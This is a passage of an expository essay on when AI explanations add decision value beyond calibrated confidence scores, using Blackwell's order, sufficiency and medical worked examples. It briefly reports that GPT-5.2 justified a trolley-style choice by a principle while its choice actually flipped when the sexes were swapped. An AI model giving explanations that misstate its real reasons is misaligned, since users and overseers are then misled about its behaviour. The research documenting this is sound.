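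Rauh and colleagues point out that checking whether a garbling exists, for any number of states, is a linear program, which a computer can easily solve for finite tables. If no garbling exists, the *Le Cam deficiency* measures how far one signal falls short of another. It is the smallest error with which the first signal can reproduce the second, and it equals the largest loss in expected payoff from using the first instead of the second, when payoffs range from 0 to 1. The deficiency of the three levels relative to the label is 0.05, because the best reproduction of the label is right for 70% of patients, while the label itself is right for 75%. A hospital that replaced the label with the three levels would lose at most 0.05 per patient in any such decision.

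### One AI system shown in three ways

All of these comparisons assume an ideal reader. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested what people learn from three displays of the same AI system's predictions. In the study, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, a type of immature cell. Too many blasts are a sign of cancer. Participants first judged 100 cells, learning the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100, seeing the AI's prediction after each judgment, and finally 180 with neither answers nor AI. One group saw the system's original scores, which were too cautious given its accuracy of about 94%. A second group saw recalibrated scores, most of them close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only the predicted label.

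The recalibration multiplied the log-odds of every score by the same constant, so an ideal reader who knows the constant can undo it. Apart from rounding to whole percentages, the two sets of scores are therefore garblings of each other and have the same value to that reader in every decision. The label is a garbling of both, so it is never more valuable to that reader than either set of scores.

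Hegeman and colleagues used the Blackwell order differently, to test whether participants' own judgments within each group became more informative after they saw the AI system's predictions. People can improve their calibration by toning down all their judgments or by learning which cells are hard to classify, but only the latter makes their judgments more informative. To remove any general overconfidence, the researchers used a fitted curve to replace each judgment with the estimated frequency of blasts among cells that the participant had judged the same way. They then checked whether the adjusted judgments from the final phase were a mean-preserving spread of those from the first, a test that is exact with only two states, blast or not.

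They chose this test because *resolution*, a common summary of how well judgments separate the two kinds of cell, can hide differences that matter for decisions. Resolution is the variance of the adjusted judgments. In their illustration, one calibrated system gives a probability of 0 to a sixth of cases, 0.5 to two thirds and 1 to the remaining sixth. Another calibrated system gives 0.21 to half of the cases and 0.79 to the rest. The two have the same resolution, but the first is better at a treatment threshold of 0.25 and the second at 0.5.

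Judgments became slightly more informative in all three groups, with no obvious difference between the groups' gains. If the scores had taught people which cells were hard, the two groups that saw scores should have gained more than the group that saw only labels. This exploratory analysis relied on a graph of pooled judgments without a statistical test, so it could have missed a small difference. The researchers' preregistered analyses of accuracy and resolution also found no credible difference between the groups' gains.

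Average calibration error, however, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among participants who had seen the original, cautious scores, and hardly changed in the other two groups. Participants had started out overconfident, and the cautious scores seem to have made them less certain overall without teaching them more about individual cells. The final phase took place without the AI system, so these results do not show which display would lead to the best decisions with it present. But two displays with almost identical information affected people differently. The Blackwell order treats such displays as equal because it assumes a reader who already knows how to interpret each score.

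## Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader of the input

In the examples so far, the doctor has mostly seen only what the AI system displays. She can usually look at the scan as well, and Guo and colleagues prove that for an ideal reader this makes the explanation redundant. Their Proposition 1 concerns any explanation that is a function of the model's input and its prediction. With X for the input, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the explanation, it states that

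R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An ideal decision maker who sees the input and the prediction has the same expected payoff with the explanation as without it, whatever the decision.

### The proof

Guo and colleagues show that each set of signals is a garbling of the other. The smaller set is a garbling of the larger because the doctor can simply ignore the explanation. In the table of probabilities, this means adding up the columns that differ only in the explanation:

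p(x, ŷ | s) = sum over z of p(x, ŷ, z | s)

The other direction starts from an identity that holds for any three signals:

p(x, ŷ, z | s) = p(z | x, ŷ, s) × p(x, ŷ | s)

The first factor on the right is the probability of explanation z given the input, prediction and state. Because the explanation is a fixed function of x and ŷ, this factor is 1 for the explanation the function returns and 0 for every other, whether or not the patient is ill. Anyone who has the input and the prediction can therefore produce the explanation without knowing the patient's state. By Blackwell's theorem, the input and prediction are then worth the same in every decision with or without the explanation.

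Guo and colleagues quote the theorem informally, requiring only a function that turns one table into the other. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the function must be a garbling, which applies the same probabilities in every state. The construction above meets this stricter condition.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for a single patient:

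p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ) × p(z | x, ŷ, s) / p(z | x, ŷ)

The last two terms are equal, so the probability of illness does not change. In an earlier example, a heatmap on a metal marker lowered the doctor's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 for ten patients, but that doctor was relying on the score. An ideal reader of the scans could work out the heatmap herself, so her probabilities for those ten patients would average 0.4 before she saw it.

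An explanation with some randomness also adds nothing for an ideal reader of the input. LIME samples random variations of the case, so its weights can differ from one run to the next, but that randomness has nothing to do with whether the patient is ill. The result also holds when the doctor has private information, because X can include things that only the doctor sees, and the heatmap is still a function of the part that the model sees.

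### The prediction is redundant too

If the reader sees the model's whole input, the same argument applies to the prediction, which is a function of that input. This is Guo and colleagues' Corollary 1:

R(X, Ŷ) = R(X)

The prediction is redundant for the same reason. Guo and colleagues conclude that offering people an explanation "assumes irrationality", and their corollary implies the same about offering a prediction to people who can see the whole input.

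The ideal reader reasons perfectly and also knows the probability of every state for every possible input. A newly qualified doctor may reason flawlessly from what she knows and still lack much of that knowledge, so "irrationality" is a strong word for falling short of the ideal.

By the corollary, an ideal reader would gain nothing from the prediction or the explanation, yet real people gain a good deal from predictions. In Haag's pooled experiments, AI support with explanations clearly helped people, but hardly more than support without them. Redundancy alone therefore can't be why explanations add so little. A more likely reason is that people still have to interpret the input themselves when they see a heatmap, whereas a prediction spares them most of that work.

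### Where the premises fail

The result requires that the reader sees the model's full input, can do any computation without effort, and has a payoff that depends only on the state and the action. The explanation must depend only on the input, the prediction and noise unrelated to the state. The reader must also know how inputs relate to states and, in some cases, how the model works.

People often see less than the model does, and Guo and colleagues describe how researchers could cause this by accident. Their method groups similar X-rays to estimate the value of the images. If an experimenter showed participants one composite image per group but computed the heatmaps from the original images, a heatmap could reveal a small shadow that the composite had blurred away. Even an ideal reader of the composite could then benefit from the heatmap.

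A doctor with limited time or computing power may not take in the whole scan, even with all of it in front of her. Guo and colleagues call such a person misinformed. She acts on a garbled version of the input, so the heatmap is no longer a function of what she has taken in. They also describe a misoptimizing person, who has the right probabilities but makes random errors when choosing an action. An explanation may help this person judge when the prediction is likely to be right, so that she can follow it instead of her own choice.

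*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) points out that Blackwell's guarantee covers only losses that do not depend on the data. Some payoffs do depend on the data. A reader of Jessica Hullman's post gave the example of a radiologist who may have to answer for a wrong diagnosis. The radiologist may prefer a tool whose reasoning she can review, even if her decisions are less accurate with it, because pointing to the tool's test accuracy is a poor excuse if something goes wrong. The same biopsy on the same patient has a higher payoff for her if she can give a reason for it, so an explanation can be valuable without changing what she does.

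Explanations can also depend on more than the input and the prediction. For example, they may show similar past cases from a database. If the most similar case is the patient's sister, who turned out to have a hereditary lung disease, that case is evidence about the patient that her scan may not contain. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) excludes this possibility from its theory by assuming that the new case is independent of the training data and the model.

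The same premise can fail when the state is a fact about the model. In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them, then picked one at random for each prompt. An auditor sees the prompt, the output and a summary of the model's internal features, and must decide whether the model's training data included toxic comments. The prompt alone has no value here because the model was picked at random. The two models can produce the same output through different internal activity, so the auditor may be able to identify the model from the summary when the output isn't enough. Guo and colleagues estimate that the three most important features alone provide about 96% of the value of all the available information.

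Chen and colleagues prove a limit for a reader who, unlike Guo and colleagues' ideal reader, starts with no intuitions about the task, such as where the prostate is on a scan. Explanations may help this reader predict the model's answer, but not the correct answer or when the model is wrong. Guo and colleagues agree that a person with no such knowledge has no grounds for judging a prediction or an explanation, unless the explanation directly gives something like the probability that the prediction is correct. The usual kinds of explanation are therefore most promising for people who have some, but not complete, knowledge of how inputs relate to states.

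These people may also learn more about the task from explanations. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), one group read explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the choice a person would probably have made. They scored 0.47 on the study's learning measure, compared with 0.32 for people who had no AI. The AI's choices alone could account for part of that difference, but people whose explanations used a random contrast scored 0.41, which suggests that the explanation's content also mattered. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found no substantial teaching effect. Its participants did three tasks and had AI help only in the second. They did no better on the third than on the first, whether they had seen explanations or only predictions.

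If the state concerns the patient, and the doctor already knows that 40% of patients with this exact scan are ill, learning how the model reached its prediction doesn't help her. The model's inner workings matter when they contain information she lacks.

### Facts stored in a language model

A language model's answer is a function of the question and the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, so Proposition 1 still holds formally. But a factual question has a fixed answer, and Guo and colleagues' ideal reader knows how inputs relate to states. She would already know the answer to every such question and have no use for a language model.

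A more realistic benchmark is a reader who reasons perfectly but does not know everything in the weights. Let W stand for the weights. If she could read them as easily as the question, a written rationale would again add nothing:

R(X, Ŷ, W, Z) = R(X, Ŷ, W)

But without W, R(X, Ŷ, Z) can be higher than R(X, Ŷ). The model learned from text written by people who knew the relevant facts, so the rationale can give her evidence about the state that the question and answer don't.

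Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient who takes the statin simvastatin can also have the antibiotic clarithromycin. The model's answer is no, and its rationale is that the antibiotic blocks the enzyme that breaks down the statin, which can then build up and damage muscle. Neither the patient's record nor the answer alone contains that fact. Once the doctor knows it, she can look for an antibiotic that does not affect the enzyme, or pause the statin during the treatment.

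An image classifier's weights store information from thousands of other scans, so a doctor who has seen fewer scans can learn from its predictions. A heatmap can only highlight part of the current scan, but a written rationale can state a fact the classifier learned from the others.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, distinguishes facts that a model must store from skills such as reasoning, which newer models can fit into fewer weights. General knowledge might narrow an institution's founding year to about 500 possibilities, but the model still has to store about 9 bits (log₂ 500) to identify the year. At the capacity of 2 to 4 bits per weight reported in studies Li cites, that is equivalent to two to five weights. Li tested models on facts ranging from well-known to very obscure. Across 93 models of known size, accuracy was closely related to size (R² = 0.91), and newer models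 were not measurably better than older ones of the same size. If models could reason their way to these answers, newer ones should have improved. However, the relationship with size is partly a result of how Li selected the questions, because Li removed those that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right.

A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete 95–98% of the facts when given the text leading up to them. But without reasoning first, they could not reliably recall 25–33% of the facts. Recall counted as reliable only if the model answered each of four versions of a question correctly more than half the time, including two that reversed the question. Reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the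 stored facts that the models could not recall directly. A rationale written before the answer may therefore bring in facts that a direct answer would have missed.

Such a rationale is useful only if the reader has some idea of how often the model's factual claims are true. If she could look up the fact for free, the rationale saves her time but tells her only what an ideal reader with a library could find out.

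### Learning about the model from earlier cases

Proposition 1 concerns an explanation's value for the decision at hand, but an explanation can also change how a person uses the model later. In the metal-marker example, ordering a biopsy for all 100 patients has a total payoff of 90. If skipping a biopsy has a payoff of 0.5 per patient, skipping it for the 10 patients whose heatmap highlights the marker, only 4 of whom are ill, raises the total to 86 + 5 = 91. After seeing several such heatmaps and learning how the patients fared, the doctor may start looking for the marker herself. If the heatmap highlights the marker whenever there is one, her total payoff then rises by 1 for every later group of 100 patients, even without the heatmap. An ideal reader of the scans would have had that gain from the start.

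Researchers test for this kind of learning by asking whether explanations help someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five AI predictors then guessed what each model would answer about a similar case that differed in one or two features. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

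(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the result is 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that the explanations contained information about the model that was hard to get from the question and answer alone.

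Depending on the model, 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and swerving into four women. It let the men die, citing the principle that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and AI judges. They raised accuracy by an average of about 0.31 for a weaker AI judge and 0.15 for a stronger one. This fits the idea that explanations help less when readers are closer to the ideal, although the stronger judge also had less room to improve.

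AI judges can do well on such tests without any explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), judges that saw only the task description, the possible answers and the case scored above 0.7 for agreement with the model on several datasets. They may have solved the task themselves. Mayne and colleagues, and Hong and Roth, measure the improvement over a judge that sees no explanation, so they don't count this baseline performance as a benefit of explanations.

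Predicting the model's answer is also different from predicting the state. The doctor will usually see the model's answer for the next patient, so she doesn't need to guess it. Knowing how the model tends to behave can help her decide whether to rely on it at all, but according to Chen and colleagues' result, it will help her spot wrong answers only if she also knows something about the disease.

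She also needs to find out when the model was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a retitled version of the re-analysis described earlier, report that feedback on the correct answers was associated with better results only when participants also had explanations. In three studies where they could follow individual participants from case to case, participants learned to agree with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

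### One value for every explanation of a task

Since no explanation of this type can take the ideal reader above R(X), Guo and colleagues define the *theoretic value of explanation* as R(X) − R(∅). The formula does not include the explanation itself, so a carefully designed heatmap and one that highlights words at random have the same theoretic value for a given task. Guo and colleagues call this "a feature, not a bug", because researchers can check whether an explanation could help with a task before they design one. If knowing the details of each case would hardly improve on the best fixed action, explaining those details can add little.

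The measure helps rule out unsuitable tasks, but its name is misleading. It measures the value of the input, so it cannot help a designer choose between explanations. A high value also does not mean that an explanation will help, because people may already be using the input well. Guo and colleagues therefore separately estimate how much value people leave unused in their own decisions.

R(X) limits the payoff a doctor can end up with, but the theoretic value does not limit how much she can improve. In the 100-patient example, the theoretic value would be 15 if the scans revealed exactly who was ill. A doctor who starts out treating everyone, for a total payoff of 30, could then improve by as much as 35.

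Even that limit can fail with a language model if R(X) is the payoff of a perfect reasoner who knows only the question and general background. A rationale can supply a fact stored in the model's weights that this reasoner lacks, which can raise a real reader's payoff above R(X). The limit holds if R(X) is the payoff of someone who knows every answer, but the theoretic value is then just the value of perfect information.

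## When a calibrated confidence score is enough

Many people who use an AI system's score cannot check it against the input. A family doctor may receive the score for a chest scan without the scan, or she may have the scan but lack the training to read it. A heatmap or a written rationale could then give her information about the patient that she couldn't otherwise get. Whether it does depends on how much of the scan's relevant information the score already contains.

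### The exact condition

A score is *sufficient* if the explanation no longer changes the probability of any state once the reader knows the score. With c for the score and z for the explanation, this means that

p(s | c, z) = p(s | c)

for every state s and every combination of score and explanation that occurs. The explanation is worthless in every decision exactly when this condition holds.

One half of the proof is straightforward. If the explanation doesn't change the probabilities, it doesn't change the expected payoff of any action, so the doctor has no reason to change her choice.

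For the other half, suppose that among patients with the same score, the probability of illness varies with the explanation. Let t be the share of these patients who are ill. The probabilities average to t, so some are above t and others are below it. Suppose also that treating an ill patient has a payoff of 1, treating a healthy one has a payoff of 0, and not treating has a payoff of t. With only the score, the doctor expects t from either action. With the explanation, she can treat the patients whose probability is above t, for an average payoff above t, and leave the rest untreated, for a payoff of t each. She gains among patients with this score, and free information cannot lower her expected payoff for patients with other scores, so the explanation has positive value in this decision. With more than two states, the same argument works for a bet on any state whose probability the explanation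 changes.

In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) give the same condition for two weather forecasters. The first is sufficient for the pair if, given the first's forecast, learning the second's does not change the probability of rain. They add that this is stricter than requiring the first to rank above the second in the Blackwell order.

In the 100-patient example, 20 patients have a score of 0.9 and 80 have a score of 0.15, and one explanation flags 20 of the low-scoring patients, including all 12 who are ill. On its own, the flag is a garbling of the score, because picking 12 high-scoring and 8 low-scoring patients at random would also give 20 patients, 12 of them ill on average. The score alone is therefore at least as good as the flag alone in every decision. But a doctor who already has the score gains 2 from the flag when not treating has a payoff of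 0.5. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the similar point that the joint pattern of several calibrated forecasts may contain information that no single forecast does.

For a single decision, the explanation is worthless under a weaker condition, that at each score one action is best or tied for best whatever the explanation turns out to be. The explanation that splits the high-scoring patients into two groups of ten meets this condition when not treating has a payoff of 0.5, but not when that payoff is 0.9. *Beyond calibration* (2022) gives the extreme case of a calibrated classifier whose score differs from the true probability for every input but is always on the same side of the decision threshold as that probability. No further information from the input could improve its accuracy.

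### Calibration and refinement

A calibrated score can be far from sufficient, as when every patient in the example gets the base rate of 0.3. DeGroot and Fienberg call a weather forecaster who always gives the base rate "well-calibrated but clearly useless".

They compare calibrated forecasters by their *refinement*. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if the second's forecasts are a garbling of the first's, so refinement is the Blackwell order on calibrated forecasters. The least refined forecaster always gives the base rate, and the most refined gives only probabilities of 0 or 1 and is always right.

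The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0, so lower is better. It is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss. The calibration loss is the average squared gap between each confidence score and the share p of patients with that score who are ill. The refinement loss is the average of p(1 − p). DeGroot and Fienberg prove that a similar split exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect the best result only if they report the probabilities they actually believe.

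| Scores on the screen | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 or 0.15 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.9, 0.6 or 0 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

Showing 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.15 makes the Brier score worse, but a record of past outcomes is enough to correct the scores. Anyone who knows that 90% of patients with a score of 1 are ill, and 15% of those with a score of 0, can change the scores back to 0.9 and 0.15. Reducing the refinement loss is harder because it requires distinguishing between patients who currently have the same score. The last row shows the result if the system uses the flag to distinguish between the low-scoring patients.

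The flag lowers the refinement loss by 0.054. This reduction is the *grouping loss*, the average squared change in the probability of illness when the reader learns the explanation as well as the score:

grouping loss = E[(p(ill | c, z) − p(ill | c))²]

With two states, the grouping loss is zero exactly when the score is sufficient. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) also connects it to decisions. The Brier score is twice the area under a curve that shows the loss from wrong decisions at each treatment threshold between 0 and 1. The grouping loss is therefore twice the explanation's average value over all those thresholds. Averaged over the thresholds, the flag is worth 2.7 for the 100 patients, and splitting the high scores is worth only 0.1. But the average is a poor guide to any one threshold, since at 0.9 only splitting the high scores has any value.

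Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, work out how much a calibrated score can cost at a given threshold by hiding differences between cases. Let g be the variance of the true probabilities among cases with score c, and let t be the threshold. With the payoffs used here, the loss per case is at least

max(0, g − v), where v = c(t − c) if c is below t, and (1 − c)(c − t) otherwise

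and at most

½ (√(g + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

The quantity v is the largest variance possible without any case crossing the threshold, so if the variance exceeds v, the score leads to the wrong action for some cases. These limits depend only on an average and a variance, so they also apply to the probabilities that a reader gets from an explanation. For the low-scoring patients, c is 0.15 and the flag produces a variance of 0.0675. At a threshold of 0.5, the flag must be worth between 1.2 and 3.4 in total for the 80 patients, and its actual value is 2. The possible loss is largest when the score is at the threshold. When the score is far from the threshold, patients with the same calibrated score can differ greatly in risk with little or no loss.

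### When the score is the true probability

An explanation computed from the input adds nothing if the score gives the true probability of each state given the whole input. For a scan, the true probability of illness is the share of patients who are ill among all those who would have exactly the same scan.

Suppose such a score is 0.6. Every scan with that score then belongs to a group of patients of whom 60% are ill. An explanation that depends only on the scan and unrelated noise can sort these scans into smaller groups, but 60% of the patients in each group will still be ill. In symbols, with c(s) for the probability that the score gives to state s,

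p(s | c, z) = average of p(s | x) over inputs x with score c and explanation z = c(s)

Tasche gives a formal version of this argument for two states and notes that Van Trees observed the result in 1968. The doctor does not need to see the scan or know how to read it, because the score contains everything in the scan relevant to the listed states. The result assumes that she has no private information. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, point out that a simple threshold on a calibrated score is optimal for someone who relies on the score alone, but may not be for someone who also has her own knowledge of the patient.

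A score can be sufficient for an ideal reader without being calibrated. Tasche shows that ranking all cases in the same order as their true probabilities is enough, because the reader can then convert each score into the right probability. Some researchers have suggested that most trained classifiers rank cases correctly. Tasche finds it plausible that higher scores go with higher rates of illness on average, but much less plausible that the order is right for every case. In the metal-marker example, 10 of the 100 patients with a score of 0.9 had a probability of only 0.4, so they should have ranked below many patients with lower scores.

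Calibration tests cannot detect differences in true probability among cases with the same score, because they measure only averages over those cases. *Beyond calibration* calls it a common confusion to think that a calibrated classifier outputs true probabilities. Good calibration is therefore not enough to show that explanations are unnecessary.

### Confidence in the top answer alone

A label and its confidence determine the probability of every state only when there are two states. Suppose an AI system's top answer for two patients with chest pain is heartburn, with confidence 0.9 for each. The remaining 0.1 is the probability of a strained muscle, which is harmless, for one patient and the probability of a heart attack for the other.

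Suppose there are 50 patients of each kind, and the probabilities are correct. Sending a patient home has a payoff of 1 if the cause is harmless and −15 if it is a heart attack, and keeping the patient for tests has a payoff of 0. If the screen shows only "heartburn, 0.9", the doctor cannot tell the two kinds of patient apart. Five of the 100 are having a heart attack, so sending everyone home has an expected payoff of 95 − 75 = 20. This is better than keeping everyone, so she sends them all home. If the screen showed all three probabilities, she would send home only the 50 patients with no risk of a heart attack, for a total payoff of 50.

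A written rationale that names the main alternative to heartburn would be worth 30 to the doctor who sees only the top answer, but nothing to a doctor who sees all three probabilities. An experiment with several possible answers can therefore make an explanation look useful only because participants saw an incomplete score.

A full list of probabilities is not enough if it is poorly refined. The system could give every one of the 100 patients a probability of 0.05 for a strained muscle and 0.05 for a heart attack. It would be calibrated for all three conditions, but no more useful than the top answer alone. A system could also be right that 10% of these patients don't have heartburn but wrong about what they do have. Similarly, DeGroot and Fienberg point out that a forecaster who is calibrated for rain in general may not be calibrated once rain is divided into several outcomes. *Reliability,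 Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split between calibration and refinement to any finite number of outcomes, so developers can measure both for the full list.

### Building the explanation into the score

If an explanation reveals which predictions are likely to be wrong, a developer could in principle use the same information to improve the score. Let the new score be the probability of each state given the old score and the explanation:

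c\* = p(s | c, z) for each state s

All patients with the same c\* have the same probability of each state, whatever their old score and explanation were. The new score is therefore calibrated, and for a reader without private information, the old score and explanation add nothing to it. For such a reader, it is worth exactly as much as the two together in every decision.

In the metal-marker example, the new score would be 0.4 for the 10 patients whose heatmap highlights the marker and about 0.96 for the other 90. The doctor would no longer need to look at the heatmap or know how often such heatmaps accompany wrong predictions. So if a reader like her can use an explanation to catch the model's errors, the model's confidence score leaves out information that the system already has. Researchers test whether current explanations contain such information by comparing how well explanations and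 confidence predict errors.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested a correction of this kind, although it does not use explanations. It divides the possible inputs into regions and replaces each score with the observed frequency of the outcome among cases with the same score in the same region. They compared it with other corrections for six pre-trained models on 14 hate speech datasets. Methods that adjusted the scores without using the input soon reached a limit, and the more elaborate ones did no better than a simple one, isotonic regression. Retraining the model's last layer, or training a second model on its inputs and outputs, led to better decisions. The correction by region improved decisions less than these two methods but needed much less computing time.

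Their estimate of the loss from hidden differences accounted for about half of the variation in how much these methods gained over simple recalibration (r² of about 0.5). Standard measures of accuracy and calibration accounted for at most a tenth of that variation. The calibrated scores had evidently left out useful information in the text, but this does not show that an explanation would have revealed it.

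### What a better score would require

To build the metal marker into the score, the developer has to know how often patients with such heatmaps are ill. In the example, only ten patients have them and four are ill, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.74. With a range this wide, the developer can't tell whether a biopsy is worthwhile at a threshold of 0.5. More cases may be hard to collect because a hospital often never learns whether the patients it did not biopsy were ill. Dividing cases more finely makes the problem worse, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues warn that regions that are too small give poor estimates.

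The doctor may be able to interpret the heatmap without any such data, because she knows that a metal marker is not a sign of disease. The developer could build this rule into the score, but only after someone notices the problem, perhaps by looking at heatmaps. This suggests that some explanations are more useful to developers, who can correct the score for all later patients, than to doctors, who see the explanations one case at a time.

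A sufficient score is sufficient for every decision, whatever the payoffs, so a developer can aim for one without knowing what doctors will use it for. Payoffs matter when the score isn't sufficient and the developer has to choose what to improve first, because adding the flag helps more at some thresholds and splitting the high scores helps more at others. Guo and colleagues suggest analysing a whole class of payoffs when the right ones are unclear. This analysis can show which explanations might still help, but not which improvement matters most to patients.

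The most serious objection is that a score is sufficient only for the states it covers, and some relevant states may not have been listed in advance. Guo and colleagues' framework requires a defined state that someone can eventually check. Suppose a system gives the true probability of pneumonia given the scan. No heatmap or rationale computed from the scan can improve on that probability as evidence about pneumonia. But a rationale might mention a broken rib, which calls for a different treatment. Once someone had thought of broken ribs, the developer could add them to the list, and the score could then convey that information too. Until then, the developer could at most add a category for "other findings". If that category had a score of 0.03, the doctor would know that something else may be wrong, but not that she should treat the patient for a broken rib.

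## Explanations that let people use knowledge the model lacks

A score can contain everything that an AI system's input reveals about a patient and still not be enough for a doctor who knows something the system doesn't. She has to combine the score with her own evidence, and the right way to combine them may depend on details of the input that the score hides. With b for her private information, the score makes the explanation worthless to her in every decision only if

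p(s | c, z, b) = p(s | c, b)

for every state. This is the sufficiency condition with her private information added to both sides. A score can meet the original condition and fail this one.

### Two coins

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. The state is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. An AI system sees only the first coin, and a person sees only the second. The second coin differs from the first half of the time, so the system's score is always 0.5. This score is calibrated and is the true probability given the system's input, but it doesn't help her guess the state. Neither does her own coin alone. If an explanation reveals the first coin, she knows the state for certain. When a correct guess has a payoff of 1 and a wrong guess 0, her expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.

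The same explanation has no value to someone who has not seen the second coin. An experiment whose participants have no private information would therefore measure its value as zero.

The explanation helps in this example only because the person cannot see the first coin. If she saw both coins, she would have the system's whole input and would not need the explanation. It only gives her part of the input, so a photograph of the first coin would be just as useful.

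The second coin must also be exactly fair. If it landed heads 51% of the time, the score would be 0.49 when the first coin showed heads and 0.51 when it showed tails. An ideal reader could work out the first coin's result from the score and would again have no use for the explanation, unless the screen rounded both scores to 0.5. Real inputs are harder to recover from the score because many different scans have practically the same one.

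### Evidence that only needs the score

The opposite case arises when the doctor's evidence and the system's input are independent given the state. Among ill patients, the scan then does not help to predict her evidence, and the same is true among healthy patients. In symbols, p(b | x, s) = p(b | s), and Bayes' rule gives

p(s | x, b) ∝ p(s | x) × p(b | s)

The scan matters only through p(s | x), which is the score if the score is the true probability. With two states, this becomes

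odds of illness = c / (1 − c) × p(b | ill) / p(b | healthy)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio* of the doctor's evidence. An explanation computed from the scan and unrelated noise changes neither factor, so it adds nothing to any decision.

For example, suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.6, so 60 of them are ill, and the doctor has a blood test that is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The test is positive for 48 of the 60 ill patients and 8 of the 40 healthy ones, so a patient who tests positive has a probability of 48/56, or 0.86, of being ill. A heatmap showing that the shadow is in the left lung doesn't change that probability.

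Instead of the blood test result, the doctor now knows which lung each of the 100 patients once had surgery on. She receives the score without the scan. When the shadow is on the same side as the surgery, it is often only a scar, and 20 of these 50 patients are ill. When it is on the other side, 40 of the 50 are ill. Neither the side of the surgery nor the side of the shadow predicts illness on its own, but together they move the probability to 0.4 or 0.8. The table shows the total payoff on the same scale as in earlier examples, with 0.5 for not treating.

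| What the doctor knows besides the score | Without the heatmap | With the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| The blood test | 70 | 70 |
| The side of the surgery | 60 | 65 |

The blood test is the more valuable knowledge, but only the doctor who knows about the surgery benefits from the heatmap.

If the score is calibrated but isn't the true probability, an explanation can change the first factor in the formula for the odds. A score that incorporated the explanation would then be enough for every doctor whose own evidence is, given the state, independent of the input and the explanation.

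Independence also fails when the system has already used the doctor's evidence. Suppose she has a patient's positive blood test and the system gives a score of 0.86. If the system used the test result, the probability is 0.86. If it did not, she should multiply the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 0.96. At a treatment threshold of 0.9, she should treat only in the second case. When records are sometimes incomplete, she can check which case she is in from a list of the inputs the system used.

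Two effects of the same disease, such as a shadow on a scan and a protein in the blood, are often close to independent once we know whether the patient has the disease, but causes that act together are generally not independent once we know the outcome. For example, a system might give the same risk of a bad reaction for two drugs, only one of which becomes more dangerous when the kidneys are failing. A doctor who knows that the patient's kidneys are failing needs to know which drug produced the warning.

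### Substitutes and complements

Economists have terms for how the value of one signal depends on another. According to Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, two signals are *complements* if, in all decision problems, each becomes more valuable when the other is available. They are *substitutes* if each becomes less valuable. Complements V and W therefore satisfy

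R(V, W) + R(∅) ≥ R(V) + R(W)

and substitutes satisfy the reverse. Half of the left side is the value of a lottery that reveals both signals or neither. Half of the right side is the value of a lottery that reveals one signal or the other and says which. Asking whether the inequality holds in every decision is therefore a question about the Blackwell order, and Börgers and colleagues characterise complements and substitutes through a comparison of this type.

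To value an explanation, we start with a doctor who already has the score. In the table, her payoff is 60 with the score alone and stays at 60 if she also gets either the heatmap or the side of the surgery. It rises to 65 if she gets both, so the two are complements. A heatmap that highlights a metal marker is instead a substitute for what she knows if the radiographer has already told her about the marker, because it then adds nothing.

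Few pairs of signals have the same relationship in every decision, so Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, define substitutes and complements for one decision problem at a time. In their example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are probably substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is only loosely related to either but closely related to the gap between them.

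Chen and Waggoner also prove that signals are substitutes in every decision only in trivial cases, where any one signal conveys everything they convey together. Their proof uses a version of the definition that also covers partial information about each signal. Nontrivial signals can be complements in every decision, as the two coins are, even if both coins are moderately biased in the same direction.

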